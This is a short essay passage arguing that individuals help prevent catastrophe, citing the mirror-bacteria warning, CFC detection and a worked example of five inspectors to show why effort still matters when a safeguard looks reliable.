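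Other effort *enables* people to act when they otherwise couldn't. The 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria couldn't ban anything, but their work gave funders and governments a reason to act. The chemists who measured a banned CFC in air samples did the same for the ozone treaty, because governments can't press a country to stop emissions that nobody has noticed. A response may look reliable only because people do this work, so its past success is a poor reason for them to stop.

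Someone who wants to help may make a greater difference at a neglected step in preventing extinction than in a field where many capable people already work. Extra effort can even do harm if it leads others to do less, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

Conclusion (c) can also be true for each person but lead to disaster if everyone acts on it. Suppose five inspectors each have an independent 50% chance of stopping a danger, so *q* is 97%. If one resigns, *q* falls by only three percentage points, to 94%. If all five resign because each adds so little, *q* falls to zero.

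The governments, companies and scientific communities that people rely on are made up of people facing this same choice. A minister deciding whether to fund inspections, or an engineer deciding whether to report a fault, helps determine *q*.
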